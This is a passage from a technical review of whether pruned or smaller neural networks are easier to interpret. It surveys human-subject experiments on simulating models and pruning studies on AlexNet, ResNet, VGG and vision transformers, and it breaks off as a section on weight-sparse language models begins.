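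These arguments concern different quantities, so the same reduction in weights can help by one standard and harm by another. For example, two neighbouring, fully connected layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them. One can cut these to about 1,000 by removing nine tenths of the weights and keeping all the units, or by keeping only 32 units in each layer and all the connections between them.

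| | Original | Fewer connections | Fewer units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights between the layers | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Units in each layer | 100 | 100 | 32 |
| Average connections per unit in the second layer | 100 | 10 | 32 |

The two results are about equally good for someone who reads weights one by one and worries about copies like those in the 300-weight network. Someone searching for circuits by brute force would much prefer fewer units, because a layer of 32 has about four billion subsets and a layer of 100 has about 10³⁰. Superposition is a reason to keep the units, since the same features may otherwise have to share fewer of them. Dubova and colleagues' point about sparse models is another, because each unit then has ten connections to trace instead of 32. The number of layers is the only count for which Barceló and colleagues proved that smaller multilayer networks can be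 easier to query, and neither change affects it.

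## Experiments with people reading small and large models

Only experiments can show whether a unit with ten connections is easier for a person to follow than one with 32. Several research groups have had people work through models, predict their outputs or look for their mistakes. The models range from a formula with three numbers to a vision network with 89 million parameters.

### Working through a model by hand

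Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability. Participants needed only school arithmetic, because the pages for the regression and the network led them through the calculation with blanks to fill in. The researchers invented the data, with two to five inputs per case, so that nobody could draw on outside knowledge. They dropped a planned version with ten inputs because people in a pilot study took so long.

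Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one case, which directly tests simulatability. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. For this "what if" question, participants could see their earlier calculations for the regression and the network but had no blanks for redoing them. Someone who guessed would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time. The results below are for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

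| Model | First question correct | "What if" question correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People clearly did best with trees. On the first question, the difference between regressions and networks could easily be chance, but on the "what if" question regressions had a real advantage, and answers about networks were not significantly better than guesses. The first column overstates how well people understood all three models, because some correct answers may have been guesses. If everyone either worked out the answer correctly or guessed, only about 54 per cent worked it out for the tree, 27 per cent for the regression and 20 per cent for the network. Yet these networks were tiny. The one printed in the paper has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and 18 weights,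 although a footnote describes a single hidden layer. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network.

Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations needed to run the model predicts how well people do. This number can vary a lot between inputs to the same model. In their example tree, one input takes five branches and 17 operations to reach an answer, and another takes ten branches and 32 operations, which supports Lipton's point about decision trees. People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for trees, but showed no clear trend for regressions or networks.

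The paper's summary states more generally that accuracy falls as operations increase. That holds across the three kinds of model, but every network needed more operations than any regression, so we cannot tell whether people did worse on networks because there was more to calculate or because networks are harder to follow for some other reason. The researchers acknowledge this. They tentatively suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only networks needed that many.

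The printed network also shows that the "what if" question can be easy for someone with the right background. The inputs are −85 and −17, and the question is what happens if the first becomes −89. In the second hidden layer, two units have totals of about −221 and −85, which the ReLU turns into zero, and the third has input weights that round to zero. Such a small change cannot bring any of them above zero, so the answer stays the same. Someone who knows how a ReLU behaves can see this without redoing the arithmetic, but most participants had presumably never seen one. This lack of training may partly explain their poor results on networks.

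### Lines, terms and new concepts

Operation counts give every step the same weight. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) varied several kinds of complexity separately. The researchers hand-wrote decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, to resemble the ones that machine-learning programs produce. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, again to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge. Participants had to give a recommendation that followed from the rules, check whether a given recommendation did, or decide whether that answer would change if the alien's circumstances changed.

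The researchers varied the number of rules from two to ten, the number of terms in each rule's conclusion from two to five, how often the same condition appeared in different rules, and the number of new concepts from one to five. For example, several rules might depend on whether an alien has "a fever, or a cough and a rash". The reader has a new concept to work out whether this phrase is written out in each rule or given a name on a separate line and referred to by that name.

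Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and the other checks. New concepts slowed them down most, each adding about six seconds to the time for a correct answer in both the meal and the medicine version. Each additional rule added about one second and each additional term about two, but these effects were statistically significant in only one version. Repeating conditions had no significant effect. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when concepts had names and lines of their own than when the rules spelled them out. The researchers had expected names to help.

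None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think people took more time instead of making more mistakes. They would expect the same difficulties to cause errors under a time limit. They also excluded everyone who could not do the practice questions, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at the task.

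A hidden unit in a neural network resembles a named concept in the rule sets because a reader must work out its value and then use it in the next step. If the result for rule sets also holds for neural networks, people might work through a network with fewer units more quickly than one with fewer connections, even when the two have about the same number of weights. This concerns only the time it takes to follow a calculation and does not answer the objection from superposition.

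### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A person may be able to calculate what a model will do without noticing when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. The small model used two features:

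price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The large model used the same three numbers and added weights for six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's predictions, but all of them saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

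In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then faced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A control group had no model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. People who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than everyone else, including those who saw no weights. The two models contain three and nine numbers, so six more numbers were enough to make seeing the weights hinder people's guesses instead of helping them.

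On ordinary apartments, the models were more accurate than the participants, who would have done better to copy the predictions. The researchers expected people's estimates to stay closer to the small open model's predictions than to the large hidden model's, but found no significant difference. Having a model improved people's estimates, and the small open model helped about as much as the hidden ones.

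The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error in the model's prediction. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, while the same apartment with one bathroom would come to $816,000. Two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment are not worth $700,000. People with an open model could see the weight that causes this error, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who could not see the weights. The number of features had no strong effect on how much people corrected it. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 although the small model predicted $1,190,000. People without any model came closer to the true price than people with one, and those with open models did worse than those with hidden ones.

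A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the prediction. If someone first said $800,000, saw a prediction of $1,200,000 and settled on $1,000,000, they had moved halfway. People moved about as far for the small open model as for the large hidden one. But this time those with open models were no worse at correcting the traps.

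Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. One is anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before making their own estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed accurately, so their anchor was far too high. Those who couldn't see them often assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout, and they guessed lower. In the third experiment, everyone's anchor was their own first estimate. The other is information overload. People busy with the weights and the arithmetic may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

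The fourth experiment tested whether the effect depended on anchoring or could come from overload alone. Its 800 participants used only the two-feature model and did not have to guess its predictions, so they had no guess of their own to anchor on. People who saw the weights still corrected the model's errors on the trap apartments less. Half the participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and among them, corrections did not differ significantly between open and hidden models. The effect therefore does not require anchoring, and failure to notice the odd layout is a plausible cause. It is less certain that this failure should be called "overload", since the open model had only three numbers and a warning that tells people exactly where to look would probably help no matter what had distracted them.

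There is only weak evidence that people trust a model more when they can see how it works. In the first experiment, people reported more confidence in the small open model than in the large hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no significant difference. If people trusted the small open model more, they should also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, but they did not.

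These results count against a common argument for small models, that people who can follow a model will see when not to rely on it. But the small open model was still the easiest to predict, and its users did no worse than others on ordinary cases, so the results are not a case against small models in general. The harm on unusual cases seems to have disappeared when people made their own estimate first or received a warning. A hospital that adopted a short scoring formula might therefore ask doctors for their own judgement before showing them the score. However, the experiments tested only one kind of model in one setting, and people may have thought the small model simplistic because they could see six features that it ignored.

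### Reading one unit at a time

Nobody can work through a modern vision network by hand, so experiments on these networks test whether people can tell what a single unit responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. For convolutional networks, a "unit" is a filter's output across all positions, not at just one.

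A participant saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. Two new images appeared between the two groups, and the participant had to pick the one that activated the unit more. This task resembles Abbasi-Asl and Yu's inspection of AlexNet's filters, but it tests whether the viewer has learned anything from the images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks. In a separate condition, the reference images were synthetic ones that a program had adjusted to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

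With natural images, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs appeared slightly harder. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not help overall. Synthetic images were less useful than natural ones for every network the researchers tested with them.

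Zimmermann and colleagues did not find clearer units in larger networks in this range of sizes, though the theory of superposition had given a reason to expect them. Their result also doesn't imply that shrinking a network makes its units clearer. If a unit in a network of 7 million parameters is about as readable as one in a network of 89 million, the smaller network's advantage is that it may have fewer units to read. Reading even those can take a lot of work. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000.

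The score of 80 per cent also depended on an easy test, in which the two new images were among the most extreme of more than a million. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images, the stronger of which activated the unit more than about 99 per cent of images do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference pictures it fell almost to chance. Units that were easy to read in the first test were not reliably easy to read in the harder ones. People had learned what a unit's strongest images look like, but not much about its behaviour in general. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, where some units had hidden minor features, although the experiment did not test whether superposition was the cause.

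*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) disputes how much the comparison between networks can show. It points out that the test looks only at single units, which superposition may affect more in some networks than in others. It also objects that participants choosing between two images can reject one because it resembles the weakly activating group, without knowing what the unit detects. This shortcut may work better for some networks than for others. It cites later work that used an automatic measure instead of human judges, where networks differed mainly in how many very unreadable units they had. Averages over 84 units per network could easily hide such a difference. The finding that people know little about a unit beyond its strongest images comes from comparing tests on the same network, so it seems safer than the finding that all nine networks are equally readable.

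### Lay readers and expert readers

In the four sets of experiments, when people worked with a whole model, it had at most a few dozen parameters, while the vision networks had millions. None of the experiments tested sizes in between, so they don't directly show whether a network with 5,000 weights would be easier to understand than one with 50,000.

Other experiments from 2026 mostly vary what people see rather than the size of the model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) asks people to predict an AI's decisions from explanations that use rules, weights, or a mixture of both, each in a simple and a complex version. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses the same kind of task with heat maps that vary in how correctly they mark the relevant part of a graph. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people classify emails with or without a list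 of the features the system identified. These designs can help in choosing a good explanation, but they don't test whether a model with fewer weights is easier to understand.

*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) addresses size more directly, though it studies solutions to combinatorial problems (finding the best arrangement of many parts), not trained models. Its first study, with 73 lay people, found a significant link between a solution's complexity and people's preferences about which solutions were interpretable. Preferences are weaker evidence than performance. In the apartment experiments, a model that looked easy to understand did not help people catch its mistakes.

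The choice of participants matters even more for the claim that small networks can teach scientists something. Most participants were lay people doing short paid tasks online. Slack and colleagues, and Lage and colleagues, deliberately used invented data, which helps control what people know beforehand but leaves them nothing to discover about the world. Slack and colleagues regard their two questions as a minimum. If people cannot answer them, the model is not interpretable in their sense, but a correct answer shows only that someone can follow the calculation. Being able to follow it is still useful to, for example, a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and see how it would change if one fact were different.

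One result hints that people learn about the subject from a small model. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions than other people did, apparently because they had learned its prices per bathroom and per square foot. This knowledge is useful for ordinary apartments but would mislead them about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

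The researchers used the open model more successfully than their participants did. They saw from its weight of $350,000 per bathroom that it would overprice small apartments with many bathrooms, and they used such apartments to test whether participants would notice the error. They note that finding this flaw would have been much harder with a hidden model. The researchers understood linear regression and were looking for a flaw, while the participants were paid a dollar or two to price a dozen apartments.

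## Experiments that remove filters and weights from image networks

The nine networks in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment differed in design and training as well as size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size. Pruning comes closer, because researchers compare a trained network with what is left after they remove parts of it. Some have removed whole filters, as Abbasi-Asl and Yu did with AlexNet, while others have removed individual weights and kept every filter.

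### Choosing filters by the cost of losing them

Abbasi-Asl and Yu measure the importance of a filter by how much accuracy the network loses without it. They call this the classification accuracy reduction, or CAR. For filter i in layer L of a network N,

CAR(i, L) = Acc(N) − Acc(N without filter i of layer L)

where Acc is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly. The index can be negative, since a network sometimes does slightly better without a particular filter.

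The method computes the index for every filter in a layer, removes the filter with the lowest value along with its connections to the next layer, and then recomputes the indices for the remaining network. Recomputing matters when filters duplicate each other. Suppose filters A and B do the same job, so that removing either one lowers accuracy by 0.1 points but removing both lowers it by 5. Removing a third filter, C, lowers accuracy by 1 point. Ranking the filters only once and removing the two lowest would remove both A and B. With recomputation, B's index rises to 4.9 after A is removed, so the method removes C next.

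The method is slow, taking about 45 minutes per round for AlexNet's first layer and 72 hours to go through all 96 filters. It is also greedy: it always takes the step that looks best at the time. Abbasi-Asl and Yu acknowledge that it may therefore miss a better combination of filters. They computed the index on half of the ImageNet test images and measured the final accuracy on the other half, so the choice of filters could not be tailored to the images used for the final test.

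In some runs they also fine-tuned the network (retrained it briefly) after a removal. They did not change the pruned layer's weights, and they adjusted the next layer most. The table shows how many filters remained when accuracy had fallen from 57 to 54 per cent.

| Layer | Original filters | Left without fine-tuning | Left with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 82 | 58 |
| 2 | 256 | 189 | 153 |
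| 3 | 384 | 287 | 214 |
| 4 | 384 | 279 | 225 |
| 5 | 256 | 171 | 176 |

Fine-tuning made it possible to remove many more filters from every layer except the fifth, where, oddly, five more remained than without it. The CAR index also worked better than an older rule that removes the filters with the smallest average outgoing weights. With half of a layer's filters removed, networks pruned by CAR were 16 to 25 per cent more accurate than those pruned by the older rule, depending on the layer, even without fine-tuning.

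### What the removed filters did

Of the first 20 filters the method removed from each layer, 15 in layer 1 and 14 in layer 2 responded mainly to colour. Abbasi-Asl and Yu take this as a sign that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. The figures are less striking if colour filters are common. If half of the 96 filters in layer 1 were colour filters, removing 20 at random would take out about ten of them.

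Abbasi-Asl and Yu also describe the removed filters as redundant, but a filter can have a low index either because other filters do the same job or because that job is rarely needed. If colour contributes little to recognising objects, colour filters would have low indices even if no two were alike.

They had sorted the filters into groups by eye, and their evidence for redundancy is that pruning removed 103 of the 256 filters in layer 2 but tended to leave at least one in each group. However, random pruning would have done this too. Removing that many filters at random would leave at least one member of a group of eight more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

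The groups that lost few filters are better evidence that the method chose well. In layer 2, it removed none of the eight filters that responded to diagonal patterns, none of the six that responded to the opposite diagonal, and only one of the nine that responded to curves. Random pruning would spare all 14 diagonal filters less than once in a thousand tries, though this somewhat overstates the evidence because these groups stood out among many. In layer 3, the method removed 170 of 384 filters (44 per cent), including four of the eight that responded to dogs' heads. Random pruning would remove about as many dog-head filters, though Abbasi-Asl and Yu regard the loss as a sign that these filters were redundant.

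*ConceptFlow* (2025) offers separate evidence that networks contain duplicates. It traces the connections through which one filter passes a recognisable concept to a filter in the next layer, then sets some of these connections to zero. Removing a small share of them reduced accuracy very little, which fits its observation that many pathways have backups with similar meanings.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu also use a variant of their index to describe filters in words. They remove one filter and measure the loss of accuracy separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The names of the classes that lose the most accuracy serve as a description of the filter. Removing one filter in layer 5 hurt accuracy most for classes including arch bridges and soup bowls, and least for classes including mailbags and altars. The nine image patches that activated this filter most showed smooth elliptical curves,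 which is consistent with the classes most affected. A second filter mattered most for classes with insects' or birds' heads, and a third for long objects such as oboes and banjos.

This could be useful to a doctor who needs a filter described in words, and it is based on how the filter affects the output, which pictures of strong activations do not show. But Abbasi-Asl and Yu judged the agreement by eye and illustrated it with only three filters, all among the most important in their layer. With 1,000 classes, some will also rank near the top by chance.

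### How much smaller the pruned AlexNet was

Abbasi-Asl and Yu's largest reduction in filters was in layer 3, from 384 to 214, a factor of 1.79. This does not support the claim in their abstract that the compressed networks keep the diversity of the original filters with "an order of magnitude fewer filters".

They also report that storage space shrank by factors of 8 to 21 after they applied a second method, Deep Compression, which removes small weights, stores the others with less precision and gives the most common values the shortest codes. Deep Compression alone shrinks layer 3 by a factor of 11.85, which multiplied by the first method's factor of 1.79 gives about 21. It saves memory but still leaves 214 filters to look at.

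The factor of 1.79 applies to only one layer, because Abbasi-Asl and Yu pruned the layers one at a time for these results. With only layer 3 pruned, AlexNet still has 1,206 of its 1,376 filters, and somebody inspecting layers two to five would look at 9,990 image patches instead of 11,520. Cutting all five layers to their fine-tuned sizes at once would leave 826 filters, or 60 per cent. That network's accuracy would probably be below 54 per cent, since pruning each layer by itself lowers accuracy by about three points.

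The loss, three points on average, also varied widely between classes. Depending on the layer, only 37 to 49 per cent of the classes stayed within three points of their original accuracy, and the rest lost more. This matters for the medical use that Abbasi-Asl and Yu have in mind, where one of the classes might be a rare disease.

They also applied the method to ResNet-50, a newer network with 50 layers and shortcuts that carry activations past some of them. Accuracy fell from 75 to 72 per cent after they removed half the filters in the first layer and fine-tuned the rest of the network. Their index had a smaller advantage over the older rule in that layer than in AlexNet, and they suggest that ResNet-50 may have fewer redundant filters.

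Abbasi-Asl and Yu inferred the gain in interpretability from the smaller number of pictures, without testing whether anyone understood the smaller networks better. At these rates of pruning, that gain is small. Networks trained on ImageNet are also a poor source of domain knowledge, unlike the models of visual neurons that researchers have pruned in a similar way.

### Eight patterns in place of thousands

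Some newer networks contain far more repetition than Abbasi-Asl and Yu found in AlexNet. An ordinary convolutional filter both compares neighbouring positions in the image and combines the outputs of all the filters in the previous layer. Depthwise-separable networks such as ConvNeXt do this in two steps. They apply a separate small spatial filter to each channel (the activations from one source across the whole image), then use another set of weights to mix the channels at each position.

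*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* reports that most of the thousands of spatial filters in depthwise separable convolutional networks can be made from just eight patterns by multiplying every value in a pattern by one number and adding another. Networks that keep their spatial filters fixed to these eight patterns throughout training reach over 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

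In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) give short mathematical descriptions of all eight. One filter blurs the image, one sharpens it, and the other six measure how values change from one position to the next, four of them at a very fine scale. When Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the learned filters in a version of ConvNeXt with these idealised ones, the network was almost as accurate as before. This is an unusually good example of decomposability in Lipton's sense, because people who work with images already know what blurring and sharpening do.

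However, the spatial filters contain only a small part of the weights. In the simplest design, a layer with C channels and filters of k by k pixels has k²C weights in its spatial filters and C² weights for mixing the channels. With filters of 7 by 7 pixels and 768 channels, the layer has 37,632 filter weights and 589,824 mixing weights, so 94 per cent of its weights are for mixing. Someone who knows the eight patterns can read the spatial filters, but the patterns alone don't reveal how the network mixes the channels, which largely determines whether a unit deep in the network responds to wheels or to dogs' heads.

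### Removing weights but keeping the units

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three hypotheses about pruning individual weights. Pruning might not affect interpretability until it also reduces accuracy. It might improve interpretability, if unnecessary weights only obscure a simpler function. Or it might reduce interpretability, if a network with fewer weights has to pack its concepts so closely together that people can no longer recognise them.

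They tested these hypotheses on ResNet-50. In each round they removed 20 per cent of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. (They write that they removed the weights with the "highest magnitudes", but they must mean the lowest, since the methods they cite remove the smallest weights.) After eight rounds, with 16.8 per cent of the weights left, the network was as accurate as the original. With 10 per cent left, its accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

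To measure interpretability, they used network dissection, which relies on images whose pixels people have labelled with colours, textures, objects, scenes and other concepts. The program marks the places in the images that produce the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. For each concept, it then divides the area that is both marked and labelled with that concept by the area that is marked, labelled with it, or both. The unit counts as interpretable if the result is above 0.05 for at least one concept.

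This test is lenient, so a unit that responds to several unrelated things can easily pass. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 3,000, and 200 pixels belong to both areas. The ratio is 200 / 3,800, or about 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector although four fifths of the pixels it marks are not on a dog.

Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers, in three networks trained from different random weights. The number of interpretable units and the number of concepts they detected barely changed until only 16.8 per cent of the weights remained. After that, both numbers and accuracy gradually declined, and concepts for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler ones. Frankle and Bau conclude that the hypothesis of no relationship between pruning and interpretability was right. Pruning removed weights that were unnecessary for both accuracy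 and interpretability, but it didn't make the units easier to interpret.

With 89 per cent of the weights gone, nearly 80 per cent of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70 per cent of those still detected the same concept, which implies that only a little over half of the original units kept their concept. A scientist who had labelled the original network's units would therefore have to check the labels again after pruning.

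These results are compatible with Abbasi-Asl and Yu's argument, which rests on having fewer filters to inspect. Frankle and Bau's pruned networks kept all their units, so pruning could improve interpretability only by making individual units clearer. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,048 units were interpretable. Removing 500 of the others would raise the interpretable share from 49 to 65 per cent without changing the remaining units. But if the network needed those 500 units, the remaining ones might have to take over their features and become harder to read, as in Elhage and colleagues' small networks. Frankle and Bau mention both possibilities but tested neither.

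Von Rad and Seuffert's *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) tested both kinds of pruning on GoogLeNet, along with a variant that removes some of the inputs to each filter. It scored the units with an automatic measure related to the image test that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people. The correlation between the share of weights removed and the average score was only 0.092, so on this measure, removing filters did not make the remaining ones clearly easier or harder to interpret.

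The measure has a serious weakness, because units also scored highly in some pruned networks that had not been retrained and classified images almost at random. Von Rad and Seuffert explain that a network that distinguished little besides colours would have very predictable units but give mostly wrong answers. A high score therefore means that people can probably tell what activates a unit, which helps little if the network has learned nothing useful.

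Adding units might make them clearer even if pruning doesn't. *DUNE* (2026) takes a unit that responds to several things and splits it into several units, each connected mainly to the earlier units associated with one concept. Suppose a unit's weights on four earlier units are 2, 1, 3 and 1, and the first two of these respond to wheels and the last two to faces. Splitting it gives a wheel unit with weights 2, 1, 0 and 0 and a face unit with weights 0, 0, 3 and 1, and their outputs add up to exactly the original value. The function and the number of non-zero weights among these connections stay the same, but there are more units, and each has a clearer meaning. This fits the theory of superposition better than the idea that a network with fewer parts is easier to read.

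### Heat maps from pruned networks

Much of the later research measures interpretability with saliency maps instead of single units. *Less Is More* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2023) is unusual because it tested pruned networks with people. It pruned VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a thirty-second of that number. It explained the outputs with Grad-CAM, which combines activations and gradients into a coarse heat map of the regions that mattered most.

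Online workers completed 37,500 tasks with these maps. Some tasks had a correct answer, and others required a judgement, such as which of two maps for the same photograph seemed more reasonable. People did better on both kinds of task with the network pruned to half its parameters than with the original, and the pruned network also classified images more accurately. Heavier pruning made the results worse. Mild pruning therefore seems to help people a little. In the judgement tasks, however, people may prefer a map because it covers the object they would look at themselves, whether or not it describes what the network does.

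Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, replaced the human judges with outlines of the objects in each image. One of their scores is the share of a map's total heat that falls inside the outline. They pruned two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and Swin. (A vision transformer divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from different patches, instead of relying on sliding filters.)

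The researchers looked for "sweet spots", levels of pruning at which both accuracy and the map scores were higher than for the original network. ResNet-18 had one with 15 per cent of its weights removed, and ResNet-50 had one with 25.8 per cent removed. Swin had a partial one at 50 per cent, where one of the scores got worse, and ViT-B/32 had none. The best level also depended on the task. ResNet-18 was best at locating objects without labels when 85 per cent of its weights were removed. Because the researchers compared so many levels and scores, some of these peaks may be due to chance.

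For the two ResNets, the map scores stayed level or rose at high levels of pruning while accuracy fell. This reveals a problem with scoring maps against object outlines. If a network identifies a fish by the water around it, an accurate map would highlight the water and get a low score. The score measures whether the map highlights the object, which depends on both the network and the mapping method. It does not measure what Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy.

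Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, tried to test descriptive accuracy more directly. They pruned a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten kinds of object, then covered the pixels of each image in the order of importance given by its saliency map. If the map correctly shows which pixels matter, the network's accuracy should fall quickly. With simple gradient maps, accuracy fell faster after 10 to 20 per cent of the weights were pruned. With a more elaborate kind of map, pruning helped only from about 30 per cent, and most at 50 to 70 per cent, although the maps looked noisier again at that level.

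Suwal and colleagues also used a program to group image regions that produced similar activations, and examined the groups for the parachute class. In the original network, the main groups showed brightly coloured canopies against the sky. From 30 per cent pruning onwards, canopies were grouped with water and unrelated textures, and at 70 per cent most groups were mixed or irrelevant, even though accuracy had barely changed. This seems to conflict with Frankle and Bau, who found no decline until accuracy fell. But Frankle and Bau's evidence is stronger, because they counted concepts across 2,048 units, while Suwal and colleagues judged one class by eye in a small network.

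The kind of pruning may also affect how faithful heat maps are. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues pruned networks that label the parts of a scene and estimate depths or surface angles. Grad-CAM maps stayed about as faithful as before when up to 90 per cent of individual weights were removed. When filters or channels were removed, the maps often became less faithful at high levels of pruning. However, the researchers used a different network or training set-up for each pruning method, so the method alone may not explain the difference.

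Tests that cover up pixels can also make maps look better when the network has only become more fragile, as *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows on vision transformers. After pruning, the networks lost confidence faster when Zhang deleted the pixels that the maps ranked highest, which would normally be a sign of better maps. But they also lost confidence faster when the pixels were deleted in random order. The advantage of the maps over random order fell from 0.18 for the original network to 0.01 for one with 90 per cent of its weights removed. Suwal and colleagues compared their pruned networks with the original but not with a random order, so some of the improvement they report could also come from fragility.

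### Circuits in pruned vision transformers

Zhang mainly asked whether pruning makes a network's decisions simpler, and the study is the most thorough test of this so far. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from two vision transformers and usually retrained them afterwards. The study also included a control that most earlier studies lacked, a network retrained in the same way without pruning. Without it, one can mistake the effects of retraining for those of pruning.

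For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched for a small circuit that reproduces the network's decision about whether an image belongs to the class. Zhang selected each circuit from 74,160 nodes, most of which are single activations, and fixed the nodes outside it at their average values. Since a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed more mistakes, Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they matched their networks' decisions equally well.

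The table shows the results of the larger of the two experiments. "Modularity" measures how cleanly the units fall into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them, compared with a network whose weights have been shuffled. "Unit clarity" measures how well the units most important for a class distinguish it from other classes, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

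| | Original | Retrained only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Unit clarity | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Nodes in an average circuit | 15.0% | slightly more than original | 15.8% | 15.8% |

Pruning made the weights much more modular, but it did not reduce the number of nodes in the circuits. A circuit with 15 per cent of the nodes has about 11,000 of them, far too many for anyone to follow, and the pruned networks' circuits were slightly larger. Circuits for different classes also shared about as many of their nodes as before. The pruned circuits contained about a third or a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Their share of the surviving weights was no smaller than in the original.

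Retraining alone lowered unit clarity from 0.853 to 0.773. The network with 70 per cent of its weights removed scored slightly higher, at 0.791, so comparing it only with the original network would wrongly suggest that pruning reduced clarity. In the other transformer, pruning did lower unit clarity, so it had no consistent effect.

The size of a circuit also depends on the search method. Transformers rescale their activations at many points, so switching off some nodes can amplify the others and let a few of them compensate for the loss. Zhang limited this amplification, and without the limit the pruned networks' circuits could look smaller than the original network's. For one of the networks that had lost 90 per cent of its weights, the difference in size disappeared when the excluded nodes' activations were replaced with activations from other images instead of averages. The finding that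 pruned networks' circuits are no smaller is therefore better supported than the finding that they are larger.

To check that the circuits contained what each class depends on, Zhang pruned 70 per cent of the network's weights without retraining, then restored only the weights in one class's original circuit. The restored weights made up a few per cent of those in the network's main layers, but restoring them recovered 93 per cent of the lost accuracy, summed over the classes. Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92 to 48 per cent after pruning and returned to 92 per cent when the circuit was restored. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42 per cent of the lost accuracy.

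Classes with larger circuits, which depend on more of the original network, also tended to lose more accuracy when Zhang removed 90 per cent of the weights and retrained the network. The correlation was only moderate, at about 0.4, but it may help explain why pruning harms some classes much more than others, as it did in AlexNet.

Zhang pruned only single weights, so removing filters or other whole parts might still produce smaller circuits. Zhang also pruned after training, when the computation had already formed in a dense network. Zhang suspects that this is why the circuits did not shrink, and that a network trained with few non-zero weights from the start could organise its computation around them. The study did not test this on vision transformers.

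## Language models trained with few non-zero weights

A team at OpenAI had already tried limiting the number of non-zero weights during training, though on text rather than images. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models this way on Python code and looked for the circuits that perform simple coding tasks.

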